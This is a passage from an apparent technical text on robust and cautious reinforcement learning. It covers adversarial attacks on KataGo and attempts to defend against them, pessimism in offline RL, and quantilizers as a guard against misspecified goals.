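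An agent trained against one attacker may become too specialized in resisting that attacker. Belaire and colleagues took an agent trained against PA-AD and tested it with random errors, which are usually much easier to handle than a deliberate attack. Its score fell from 3,449 to 1,564 on the hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 6,289 to 3,414 on the half-cheetah. WocaR's score on the hopper rose from 3,136 to 3,242.

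Liang and colleagues found almost no such drop. The score of their agent trained against PA-AD fell from 3,449 to 3,325 on the hopper and from 6,289 to 6,215 on the half-cheetah. Their random errors on the hopper were at most half as large, which could explain the difference between the papers on that task. On the half-cheetah, both papers used the same limit on the errors, so the difference there remains unexplained. The large drops under random errors are therefore weak evidence of overfitting.

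The argument for training against an attacker is that keeping an agent's choices stable may not be enough to protect it. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that methods that mainly keep the agent's outputs steady have not withstood stronger attacks, while training the agent and a learned attacker in alternation can produce agents that do. However, Liang and colleagues estimate that alternating training doubles the computation and practice an agent needs, and WocaR reached better results on a simulated walking robot with about half the training.

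Liang and colleagues' results on the hopper give better evidence of overfitting than the random errors do. They tested six agents against PA-AD and SA-RL, an older learned attacker that alters observations more directly. PA-AD did more damage to four of the five agents that had not trained against it. The agent that had trained against PA-AD scored 2,521 against it, but only 1,529 against SA-RL. The pattern did not appear on the half-cheetah or the walking robot, where PA-AD was still the more damaging attacker. On the walking robot, the agent trained against PA-AD learned to hop on one leg, while WocaR's agent learned to lower its body. Liang and colleagues think the hopping may also be a sign of overfitting.

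## Go programs trained against their own defeats

The hopping robot that had trained against one attacker did much worse against another. An obvious remedy is to keep finding new attacks and training against them until none works. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried this with KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. They chose Go because it should favour the defender. An attacker can only make legal moves, and in principle a program can withstand unusual opponents without playing worse against ordinary ones.

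In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

KataGo combines a neural network with a search, as its creator, David Wu, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). Given a position, the network suggests plausible moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, called the value estimate. The search plays out promising moves and replies, applies the network to the resulting positions, and uses the results to correct the first estimates. Search is measured in visits, each of which examines roughly one more position. Tseng and colleagues estimate that, with 64 visits per move, recent KataGo networks already play above the highest human rating on record.

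KataGo learns by playing against itself. Training adjusts the network to predict the winner of each game and the moves the search picks, which makes the next round of search stronger. Nearly all of KataGo's training positions are therefore ones that two copies of the same strong player tend to reach.

### A loop of stones

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a much smaller program to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The strategy it found is now known as the cyclic attack:

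1. The attacker places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a loop.
3. The attacker surrounds the loop from the outside. KataGo's network still rates the loop as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the loop and captures all of it.

KataGo could escape by capturing the group inside the loop first. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur would get this right almost every time. The attacker is so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it, but it won 97% of its games against a 2022 KataGo network with 4,096 visits per move. Training the attacker took about a tenth as much computation as training KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack by hand.

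The attack is a distribution shift that the opponent creates on purpose. The rules and the board stay the same, but the opponent steers the game into positions that self-play almost never produced.

### Practising the lost positions

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started a small share of its self-play games from positions with loops already on the board, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. It worked well against the attack it was meant for. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games.

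Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a defended network. Its win rate rose from 0% to 92%, at an unstated number of visits, with a strategy that differed only slightly from the old one. In a later contest, one cyclic attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. After Wu added positions from that attacker's games to the training data, its win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another attacker, which built a bigger, oblong loop and won 75%. Training it from an older attacker took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train the May 2024 network. Including the older attacker's training, the total was 9%.

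Another attacker exploited a weakness unrelated to loops. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to make loops, so that it would explore more widely. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a plain-language summary of the research, describes the resulting gift attack. KataGo plays a move that needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the superko rule forbids the move because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. The delay lets the attacker rescue a large group that had looked dead. This attacker, trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

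The mistake is odd because KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that the network's predictions in these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. He suspects that the network never learned the exception, because the choice of rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions and similar shapes are usually harmless in real games. Older KataGo networks also misjudge the gift positions, so the weakness was probably there all along and practice with loops did not remove it.

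### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried iterated adversarial training, which needs no hand-picked positions. They began with the 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, and each round had two steps:

1. The defender trained on a mixture of games, 18% against the latest attacker and 82% against itself, until its win rate against the attacker levelled off.
2. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of the new defender until it won most games at a chosen number of visits or used up its budget.

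In each of nine rounds, the defender quickly learned to beat the attacker from the round before in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But the last attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits.

A fresh attacker is a harder test of whether the defence generalises. Tseng and colleagues trained one from the early version that didn't yet make loops, and it never played any of the first eight defenders. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training computation. It had found another cyclic attack, in which the defender builds part of its loop from pairs of stones that are normally a strong way to connect. When the attacker threatens to split a pair, the defender connects it, which fills the loop's last empty point, and the attacker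 captures the whole loop. The defender could have saved the loop by capturing one of several exposed stones.

The attackers used 600 visits per move in these tests, slightly more than the defender's 512, but that was not why they won. The fresh attacker still won 13% of its games with no search.

The 5% figure overstates how much computation the defence took, because about three quarters of the defender's computation went into ordinary training before the first round. The defence alone, including all the attackers it trained against, took about five times as much computation as the fresh attacker, which is still a large advantage for the attacker. Within the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders, so the computation needed to find attacks limited how many rounds the researchers could run.

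The rounds made the program harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, the fresh attacker won only 4% of games, and a second, which started from the fully trained original attacker, won 5%. Both stopped improving at about that level, whereas the original attacker had kept improving until it won almost every game against the undefended network. In ordinary play, the final defender was 107 rating points weaker than the 2022 network and lost about two thirds of the games between them, though it was still far stronger than any human.

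### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers combined information only from neighbouring points. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu suggested that such a network may evaluate a group by passing a count of nearby empty points from stone to stone. If the stones form a loop, that method could count the same points twice. He estimated that a simple rule of this kind would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to replace it.

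Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from any two parts of the board. With enough search, it played at the level of top professionals and won two of three games against them. The original cyclic attacker had never played this network, but it won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After more training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original attack as they grew stronger.

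Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025). They had the original attacker play 30 games from each of 24 openings with a loop already on the board. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional network and in 24% against the mixed one. However, they didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, a test that every defence in Tseng and colleagues' study failed.

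KataGo released its own transformer networks in summer 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports significantly stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. These gains are little evidence of robustness, since the networks in the earlier experiment became more vulnerable as they became stronger.

### Few examples and many kinds of loop

After the transformer failed, Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause. A program whose only opponent is a copy of itself has little incentive to explore. If both copies evaluate loops as safe, neither will try to capture one, so no game corrects the mistake.

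Ju and colleagues' experiment suggests that self-play doesn't fully explain the weakness. Their networks learned from a million games between strong human players, and the convolutional network was still easy to attack. Loops are probably rare in human games too, so the shortage of examples may matter more than who played the games.

Wu also emphasises how many kinds of loop there are. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he lists features that change the correct move, such as the loop's size, the shape of any space it encloses, whether the group inside can survive, and how many empty points each group has left. These features combine into an enormous number of cases. An attacker needs only one case that works and has little reason to look for others, so each round of training shows the defender a small and rather arbitrary sample.

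The nine attackers made loops of different sizes, in different places and with different stones inside, but Tseng and colleagues say that a person who could beat one would almost certainly know how to beat them all. The networks learned to handle each variant of the attack without learning the general idea. Adversarial training added examples to the uncertainty set, but the protection did not extend far beyond them.

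In the March 2026 Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, thanks to examples added by hand. He still considers the research problem unsolved, because some unusual combination will always be missing from the data.

Tseng and colleagues suggest developing more efficient ways to find attacks, so that a defender can train against many more of them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the defender while an attacker is still learning to exploit it.

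### More search at the board

KataGo's users can also change its play without retraining by giving it more visits per move. The table shows how often the attackers won as the defender searched more. A dash means Tseng and colleagues don't report a figure for that pairing.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
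| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, with a bigger loop | – | 75% | 56% |
| Final defender of the nine rounds | last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| Final defender of the nine rounds | fresh attacker | 81% | 4% | – |
| Final defender of the nine rounds | second fresh attacker | 91% | 5% | – |

More search helped in every case, but by very different amounts. With eight times as much search, the fresh attackers' wins almost disappeared. The May 2024 network still lost more than half its games with sixteen times as much search, which is about a thousand times what it needs for superhuman play. The undefended 2022 network lost 72% of games to the original attacker even with ten million visits per move.

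The difference depends partly on how soon the damage appears. In the gift attack, the loss follows within two or three moves, so a moderately deep search finds it, and the attacker's win rate drops sharply above 1,024 visits. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture. If the search stops before the capture, it relies on the network's estimate, which rates the loop as safe. The network also guides the search, so KataGo spends few visits on the threat.

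Tseng and colleagues built a position on a small board that shows both the error and the correction. Black is winning, but with 512 search visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they moved one stone to break the loop, the estimate for White fell to 1.7%. With the loop intact and 2,048 visits, the estimate was 6.5%, because the search reached far enough ahead.

Extra search is a remedy applied at deployment, but it isn't pessimism because it doesn't lower the network's estimates to account for uncertainty. It replaces some of those estimates by looking further ahead in the game and uses the rest unchanged.

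In match play, KataGo normally picks the move whose utility has the highest lower confidence bound, which penalises moves whose results varied a lot or came from few visits. The results all come from one network, so the bound can still be high when the network is consistently wrong about a loop. Wu found that this rule made KataGo stronger in matches but slowed its progress when he used it during self-play training. When Tseng and colleagues switched the rule on for the defender in the fourth round, the attacker won less often in training, presumably because the defender was playing better.

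The results show a limit of adversarial training. They don't show that pessimism would do better, because none of these studies tested a Go program with a measure of epistemic uncertainty, such as an ensemble.

An ensemble may not be enough, because the original attack also worked against Go programs from several other teams. This suggests that separately trained networks often share the same mistake, as the three networks on the snowy road did. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds won 66% of games at 256 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

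Other attacks transferred poorly. The first fresh attacker won only 4% of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits, so differently trained networks in an ensemble might have evaluated its loops differently. But the attacker may have won so rarely because it failed to steer that network into the right position. The gift attacker, for example, won no games against the 2022 network, although older networks misjudge gift positions. An attacker could also train against the whole ensemble. Even with a reliable warning, the program would still have to choose a move, because Go has no fallback action.

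## Offline reinforcement learning policies taken to new environments

KataGo's developers could generate more games against a new attacker. In offline reinforcement learning, developers train a policy only on a fixed log of past data, often because experiments would be too expensive or dangerous. Researchers in this field have worked out much of the theory of pessimism, but they developed it to handle gaps in the log, which is a separate problem from unfamiliar environments.

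### Why untried actions look good

Q-learning moves the value of each logged action a in state s towards a target:

target(s, a) = reward + γ × the maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The log contains s, a, the reward and s′. The maximum covers every action available in s′, including actions that were never taken there. As *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, training never updates the values of those actions directly. They change only as a side effect of other updates to the network.

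Suppose s′ has five actions, each with a true value of 5, and the network estimates their values as 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the maximum, 8, so it is too high. Later updates spread the error to the states that lead to s. The agent can't correct the error by trying the overrated action, which is why *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes offline learning as harder than online learning.

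### Lowering the estimates

Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed the simplest correction, pessimistic value iteration. It works backwards from the end of the task and subtracts a penalty Γ at every step:

pessimistic value(s, a) = estimated reward + expected pessimistic value of the next state − Γ(s, a)

The penalty Γ must exceed the error in the estimate with high probability. In a small task with a countable number of situations, Γ shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of times the action appears in the log. For example, a car at a wet bend might use a penalty of 6/√n for an action logged n times. Drivers in the log slowed down 100 times, with an estimated value of 6, and kept their speed 4 times, with an estimated value of 8. Subtracting the penalties of 0.6 and 3 gives pessimistic values of 5.4 and 5, so the car slows down.

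Counting is impractical when the input is a camera image. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs neither counts nor an ensemble. It adds a term to the training loss:

loss = ordinary prediction error + α × (average of log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q for the logged actions)

The sum runs over all actions in a logged state. Its logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the term is large when some action has a much higher estimated value than the logged one. If the logged action has a value of 5 and an unlogged one has 8, the term is about 3.05. It falls to 0.69 if training lowers the unlogged value to 5, and to 0.13 at a value of 3. Training can therefore push the estimate well below the true value, and α controls the strength of this effect.

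A third correction uses the ensemble minimum inside the learning target:

target(s, a) = reward + γ × the minimum over i of Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the current policy would choose in s′. The number of networks sets the degree of pessimism, as An and colleagues' formula showed. In tasks that count harm separately, as a cost, pessimism requires both lowering the estimated reward of doubtful actions and raising their estimated cost, as Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025) do in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*.

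All three corrections act during training, not at deployment.

### A guarantee about the same environment

Jin, Yang and Wang proved that, with high probability, the policy from pessimistic value iteration falls short of the best policy by at most:

2 × the expected total of Γ along the path the best policy would take

If Γ averages 0.1 over a 20-step task, the loss is at most 4. The log therefore needs good coverage only of what the best policy does. It can contain almost no examples of driving into a ditch, because the penalty keeps the agent away from it.

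Conservative Q-learning has a weaker guarantee. If α is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is no higher than its true value in the states that appear in the log. The ensemble minimum has no such general guarantee for neural networks, since all the members may overestimate the same action's value.

These results concern the environment that produced the log. Γ measures how uncertain that environment remains given the data, so it shrinks as the log grows, even if the weather later changes. With 10,000 logged examples of each action on dry bends, the penalty is only 0.06. If the car treats a snowy bend like a dry one, it will keep its speed with almost no penalty. If it treats the snowy bend as a new situation, it has no data on any action there, so every action gets the same maximum penalty. The penalty then doesn't affect which action ranks highest, and the car's choice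 again depends on how the network extrapolates.

Conservative Q-learning has a similar gap. It trains with an extra term that pushes down the values of unlogged actions, but it applies that term only in states that appear in the log.

### Unseen levels and plain imitation

In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) used the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark, which include a version of CoinRun, to test how much this matters. For each game, they trained an expert agent by ordinary online reinforcement learning and recorded a million of its steps on 200 levels. They then trained agents on this log with several offline methods and tested them on 100 new levels. One of the methods was behavioural cloning, which learns to copy the logged action in each state and has no value estimates or pessimism.

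Imitation had a higher average score than conservative Q-learning on new levels in 14 of the 16 games, though some of these differences were within the margin of error. The table gives scores for five games, including the two in which imitation did not score higher.

| | Imitation, training levels | Imitation, new levels | Conservative Q-learning, training levels | Conservative Q-learning, new levels |
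|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.27 | 4.91 | 1.89 | 0.98 |
| CoinRun | 9.48 | 8.26 | 8.58 | 7.22 |
| Miner | 12.36 | 7.85 | 6.98 | 2.21 |
| BossFight | 7.16 | 5.87 | 8.57 | 8.13 |
| StarPilot | 20.91 | 17.69 | 26.36 | 22.42 |

Conservative Q-learning was also behind on the training levels in the same 14 games, and in Climber it had barely learned to play. Because much of its deficit on new levels was already present on the training levels, this is not clear evidence that pessimism generalises badly. The more basic problem seems to be learning from 200 different levels at once.

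Imitation also has an advantage when the data come from an expert. Mediratta and colleagues therefore mixed in data from a half-trained agent, and imitation still did better on average. When they trained and tested on one level with mixed data, the offline reinforcement learning methods matched or beat imitation in most games, as earlier research had found, but this advantage disappeared when the levels varied. The researchers point out that other groups had developed these methods on single environments. Imitation also did best on new instructions in WebShop, a simulated online shop with more than a million products.

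More varied data helped every method. Spreading the same million steps of data over more levels, up to 100,000, substantially improved scores on new levels, while collecting ten times as many steps without adding levels barely improved them. The online agent that produced the data still did better on new levels than any offline method did on average.

These 2024 results measure score, not caution, so a Procgen agent that plays timidly can get the same score as one that dies early. The finding about imitation has held up well enough that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends imitation as the first baseline for any offline study. However, *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* (Kumar et al., 2023) found that offline Q-learning on varied games produced features that helped an agent learn new games quickly, though this was a different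 test because the agent could keep learning.

*Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) adds variety without collecting more data. It learns a world model from the log and trains the agent inside that model, concentrating on the imagined situations from which the agent can learn most. In one of the few direct comparisons between varied training and offline pessimism, the agent did better than leading offline reinforcement learning methods on new levels of each of seven Procgen games. Because the imagined levels come from a model of the logged ones, they may not include changes that the log contains no evidence of.

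### When pessimism teaches a false difference

In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue that the size of the penalty matters less than where it is applied. On their account, making the penalty smaller, which would be a natural response to Mediratta and colleagues, addresses the less important factor.

Suppose a log has many right turns by cars heading north and few by cars heading east. Compass direction doesn't affect how a car should turn, but a penalty for rare actions lowers the value of the turn for eastbound cars only, so the network wrongly learns that direction matters. This error may carry over to cars heading south-west, which are not in the log.

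Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-jointed arm whose hand has to reach a target. The arm's shoulder can be anywhere on a circle around the target. The agent trained with the shoulder at four evenly spaced points on the circle and was tested at others. To isolate the effect of pessimism, the researchers gave the network pessimistic values to copy instead of having it learn them from a log. Only some sets of values treated the four positions alike. The table gives the average return at new positions, with a perfect score being about 1. Its first column gives the largest amount by which a pessimistic value fell below the true one.

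| Largest understatement | Same pessimism at all four positions | Different pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

Underestimating values by ten times the best possible return did no harm, provided the error was the same everywhere. The last figure on the right exaggerates the effect on generalisation, because that agent also did badly at the training positions, with a return of 0.51. The row above is a cleaner comparison because both agents were perfect in training, and they scored 0.99 and 0.68 on new positions.

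The researchers proved a version of this for infinitely wide networks. If the pessimism respects the symmetry and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, the policy is optimal in the new environments with high probability, no matter how much the values are understated. They also proved that a mildly pessimistic set of values can generalise worse than a very pessimistic one.

Real logs rarely cover positions so evenly. In a second experiment, the agent used implicit Q-learning, another conservative method, to learn from a log with the shoulder at only one position. On new positions, it scored 0.49 with expert data and 0.32 with poor data. The researchers then added a training term that penalised the policy for responding differently to rotated copies of the same observation, and the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.85.

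The fix for badly distributed pessimism was therefore a form of training on varied conditions. It worked because the designers knew that rotation should make no difference. Nobody can write such a rule for a change they haven't thought of. The experiment also covers only one simple task.

### Taking the worst case over changed environments

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, studied what happens when a robot's joints don't move quite as its policy commands, as with a worn or faulty motor. Policies that simulated robots had learned from undisturbed logs were brittle under such changes. The researchers continued training these policies online while disturbing their actions, which made the policies more robust and took less time than training from scratch. The policies were most robust when the disturbances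 in fine-tuning matched those in the test. This method adds robust training after offline training, and it requires a simulator or a robot that can fall without being damaged.

Other methods account for the change of environment in the offline training objective. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, describe offline learning as a game. Each time the agent acts, the game draws N models of what happens next from those that are plausible given the logged data, and an opponent picks the one with the k-th lowest value for the agent. Raising N makes the value estimates more pessimistic, and raising k makes them less so. When N and k are both 1, the method averages over the models. As N grows with k a fixed fraction of N, the method approaches the worst-case objective of robust training.

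Letting an opponent choose among the models has an advantage over subtracting a penalty when they disagree. If the models disagree about which of two equally good parking spaces a car will stop in, the disagreement is harmless. A penalty on the spread of predictions would still discourage parking there, but an opponent could not lower the policy's score by choosing one space over the other. The method clearly beat earlier ones in 9 of 18 combinations of task and log. However, those tests used the environments that had produced the logs, not new ones, and the opponent could choose only from models that were plausible given the log.

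Distributionally robust offline learning adds the models that a change could produce. In the double pessimism of Blanchet and colleagues, the agent solves:

maximise over π the minimum over P̂ consistent with the log, and over P close to P̂, of R(π, P)

More data shrinks only the first set of models, because the designers choose the size of the second. The guarantee also requires a log with broader coverage, which has to include the situations that the best robust policy would meet in the changed environments as well as the original one.

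The 2025 transfer study by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the inventors of CARL, does this with several source environments and no data from the target. The designers need to know a distance within which the target lies from every source. The method surrounds each source with an uncertainty set of that radius, then calculates the worst-case value of each action:

worst-case value for source k = reward + γ × the minimum over P in Uₖ of the expected value of the next state

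Because the target lies inside every set, each of these values is a lower bound on the true one. The researchers combine them by either averaging them or taking the maximum. If three sources give lower bounds of 2, 4 and 5 for the same action, the average is 3.7, which is safe but needlessly low. The maximum, 5, is also safe because the true value must be at least as high as every lower bound. Taking the maximum also keeps a very different source from lowering the estimate. In a test on FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into holes, two sources were close to the target and one was far away, and taking the maximum avoided the harm that the distant source would have caused.

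The main test used a robot that collects empty cans. At each of two battery levels, it can search for a can or wait for someone to bring one. A successful search earns a high reward, while a failed one drains the battery and brings a large penalty. Searches succeeded 85% to 90% of the time in the seven source environments but only 10% of the time in the target. The researchers then scored each policy by its worst performance in environments within a small distance of the target.

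| | Worst case within 0.01 of the target | Worst case within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic transfer, either version | 134 | 55 |
| Adversarial training | 61 | 50 |
| Standard distributionally robust training | 54 | 51 |
| Domain randomisation | 53 | 48 |
| Trained on the target itself | 148 | 68 |

At the smaller distance, pessimistic transfer scored more than twice as high as adversarial training and came within 10% of the score of an agent trained on the target. At the larger distance, its lead over adversarial training was only about 11%.

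The conditions of the comparison favoured pessimistic transfer. The target differed from the sources by 0.75 to 0.8 in probability, and the researchers set the radius to 0.8, just enough to include it. The adversarial method guards against disturbances to the robot's actions, but the target made searches fail. Zhang and colleagues don't report the strength of its adversary or the size of the distributionally robust agent's uncertainty set. That agent scored almost the same as domain randomisation, which suggests that its set was too small for such a large shift. The task is also tiny, with only four deterministic policies.

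The pessimistic value comes from the same worst-case calculation that distributionally robust methods use during training, over environments that the designers chose to include. This calculation produces both a lower bound on value and a robust policy, so the experiment does not test pessimism against robust training. It mainly supports making the uncertainty set large enough. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that domain randomisation may do better if the designers misjudge the distance.

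### Changing course after deployment

A policy that imitates logged data can drift away from it even when the environment hasn't changed. One small mistake takes the agent to a state the data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound on the total error of imitation that grows with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length can quadruple the error. If the agent can collect corrections in the states it actually reaches, the bound grows only in proportion to the length. Park et al. (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that poor decisions in unfamiliar states, rather than in familiar ones, often held offline methods back. Using the trained value estimates to adjust the policy during the test could help.

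*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay et al., 2022) argues that any fixed policy, however pessimistic, can get stuck repeating a failed action in a new environment. In one example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A picture shows which one, but the agent has seen few such pictures. If it reads 70% of new pictures correctly, a fixed policy fails in the other 30% of rooms, because it pushes at the same locked door until time runs out. Pessimism doesn't help, since a failed attempt leaves the agent in the same state with the same value estimates. An agent that remembers which doors it has tried will go to another one.

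Their other example resembles the earlier choice between two slot machines. A driver knows the main roads well and the side streets poorly, and an adaptive agent can start down a side street and double back if it meets trouble. To do this well, it keeps a weight for every model that fits the log and updates the weights as it goes:

new weight ∝ old weight × the probability the model gave to what just happened

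Suppose a driver gives equal weight to two models, one in which the side street is clear and one in which it is blocked. A queue at the first corner has a probability of 10% under the first model and 90% under the second. If the driver sees a queue, the weights become 0.1 and 0.9, and turning back is the better choice. The researchers prove that the best policy for an agent in this position generally has to adapt, and that in some tasks the best fixed policy does far worse. Their practical method uses an ensemble of value networks instead of full models.

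The proof assumes that the goal is to maximise average return, with no extra penalty for disasters. It also assumes that this average covers only models that fit the log. If all of those models have dry roads, reweighting them will not produce one with snow.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to agents that keep learning after release. They distinguish gaps in the logged data from changes that happen after logging ends, and they think adaptation helps with both. In their view, heavy pessimism can do harm later, because if offline training makes an action almost impossible, the agent may never try it again, even when later experience would have shown that it was good. They add that an adaptive agent can still be risk-averse. This is a position paper, so it offers arguments and earlier findings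 rather than a new test.

### A level of caution chosen at run time

The penalty weight α in conservative Q-learning is set during training, so an operator who sees snow in the forecast can't raise it in a finished network. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) removes this limitation with a network that takes an additional input δ. The network outputs Q(s, a, δ), an estimate that the true value should exceed with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ gives a lower, safer estimate. Training covers many values of δ at once, so the operator can choose one at deployment.

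For a car, keeping speed might have a value of 7 at a δ of 0.5 and 3 at a δ of 0.05, while slowing down has values of 5 and 4.5. The same network would then make the car keep its speed when δ is 0.5 and slow down when δ is 0.05. The operator can choose δ, or the agent can adjust it during an episode based on what it has observed.

This is the closest that offline reinforcement learning comes to caution added after training. It also keeps the main advantage of a trained-in penalty, which is that the penalty accumulates over future steps. However, designers have to build the extra input into the network from the start.

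The bounds are also still estimated from the log, so lowering δ changes little where thousands of dry bends have left the network with low uncertainty. Hong, Kumar and Levine found that their method did better than conservative methods with a fixed level of pessimism, but they tested it on the same kinds of gridworlds and Atari games that the logs came from.

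## Quantilizers: sampling from the best fraction of trusted actions

A penalty for uncertainty does little where the networks agree or the log is large, even if their shared estimate is wrong. A quantilizer limits the damage from such errors by keeping the agent's choices close to those of a base policy that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization.

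Taylor was concerned with goals that leave something out. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of the proposal, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose goal doesn't mention market crashes. If the agent searches every available action for the one with the highest estimated utility, it may pick one that makes a fortune and crashes the market. A quantilizer chooses in three steps:

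1. Start with the base policy's probability for each action, such as how likely a person would be to take it.
2. Rank the actions by estimated utility.
3. Keep actions from the top of the ranking until their combined base probability reaches q, then choose one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

When q is 1, the agent imitates the base policy. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action that the base policy ever takes.

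*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of a misleading score. Of three possible outputs, A has a true quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, B has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48, and C has a quality of only 0.4 but the highest score, 0.64. The base policy produces A and B 49% of the time each, and C 2% of the time. The table shows what quantilizers would do with these numbers.

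| | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (q = 1) | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| q = 0.05 | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Highest score (q = 0.02 or less) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

The score helps tell A from B, and these two make up nearly everything the base policy does. With a moderate q, the quantilizer benefits from this without giving C much weight. At q = 0.05, it is already worse than the base policy.

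### A limit on every action

Write D(a) for the probability that the base policy takes action a, and Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability. The kept actions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides by q to make their probabilities add up to 1:

Q(a) = D(a) / q for each kept action, and 0 for the rest

An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the remaining probability, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

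Now let c(a) be any cost that the score leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Then:

expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy

If q is 0.01 and the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million times, the quantilizer takes one at most once in ten thousand times. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous or why.

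The sampling rule solves a max-min problem like the ones behind robust training, although the rule itself contains no minimum. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) frames the problem as choosing the policy with the best worst case over everything the score might omit. In the simplest version, the uncertainty set contains every non-negative cost whose average under the base policy is at most k.

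An adversary choosing from this set would put the whole cost on the action whose probability has grown by the largest factor, t. It can give that action a cost of k/D(a), which costs the base policy k on average and the new policy t × k. The guaranteed result is therefore:

expected score − t × k

For a given t, multiplying the probabilities of the top-ranked actions by t, starting from the best and stopping when they add up to 1, gives the highest expected score. This is a quantilizer with q = 1/t, and Taylor proved that no other policy has a better guarantee of this kind.

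An agent that always takes the same action can have an enormous t, and if the base policy never takes that action, the possible loss is unlimited. Carey points out that many methods that add a bonus for resembling human demonstrations have the same problem. If such a method still settles on a single action from a continuous range, the base policy has zero probability of taking that exact action.

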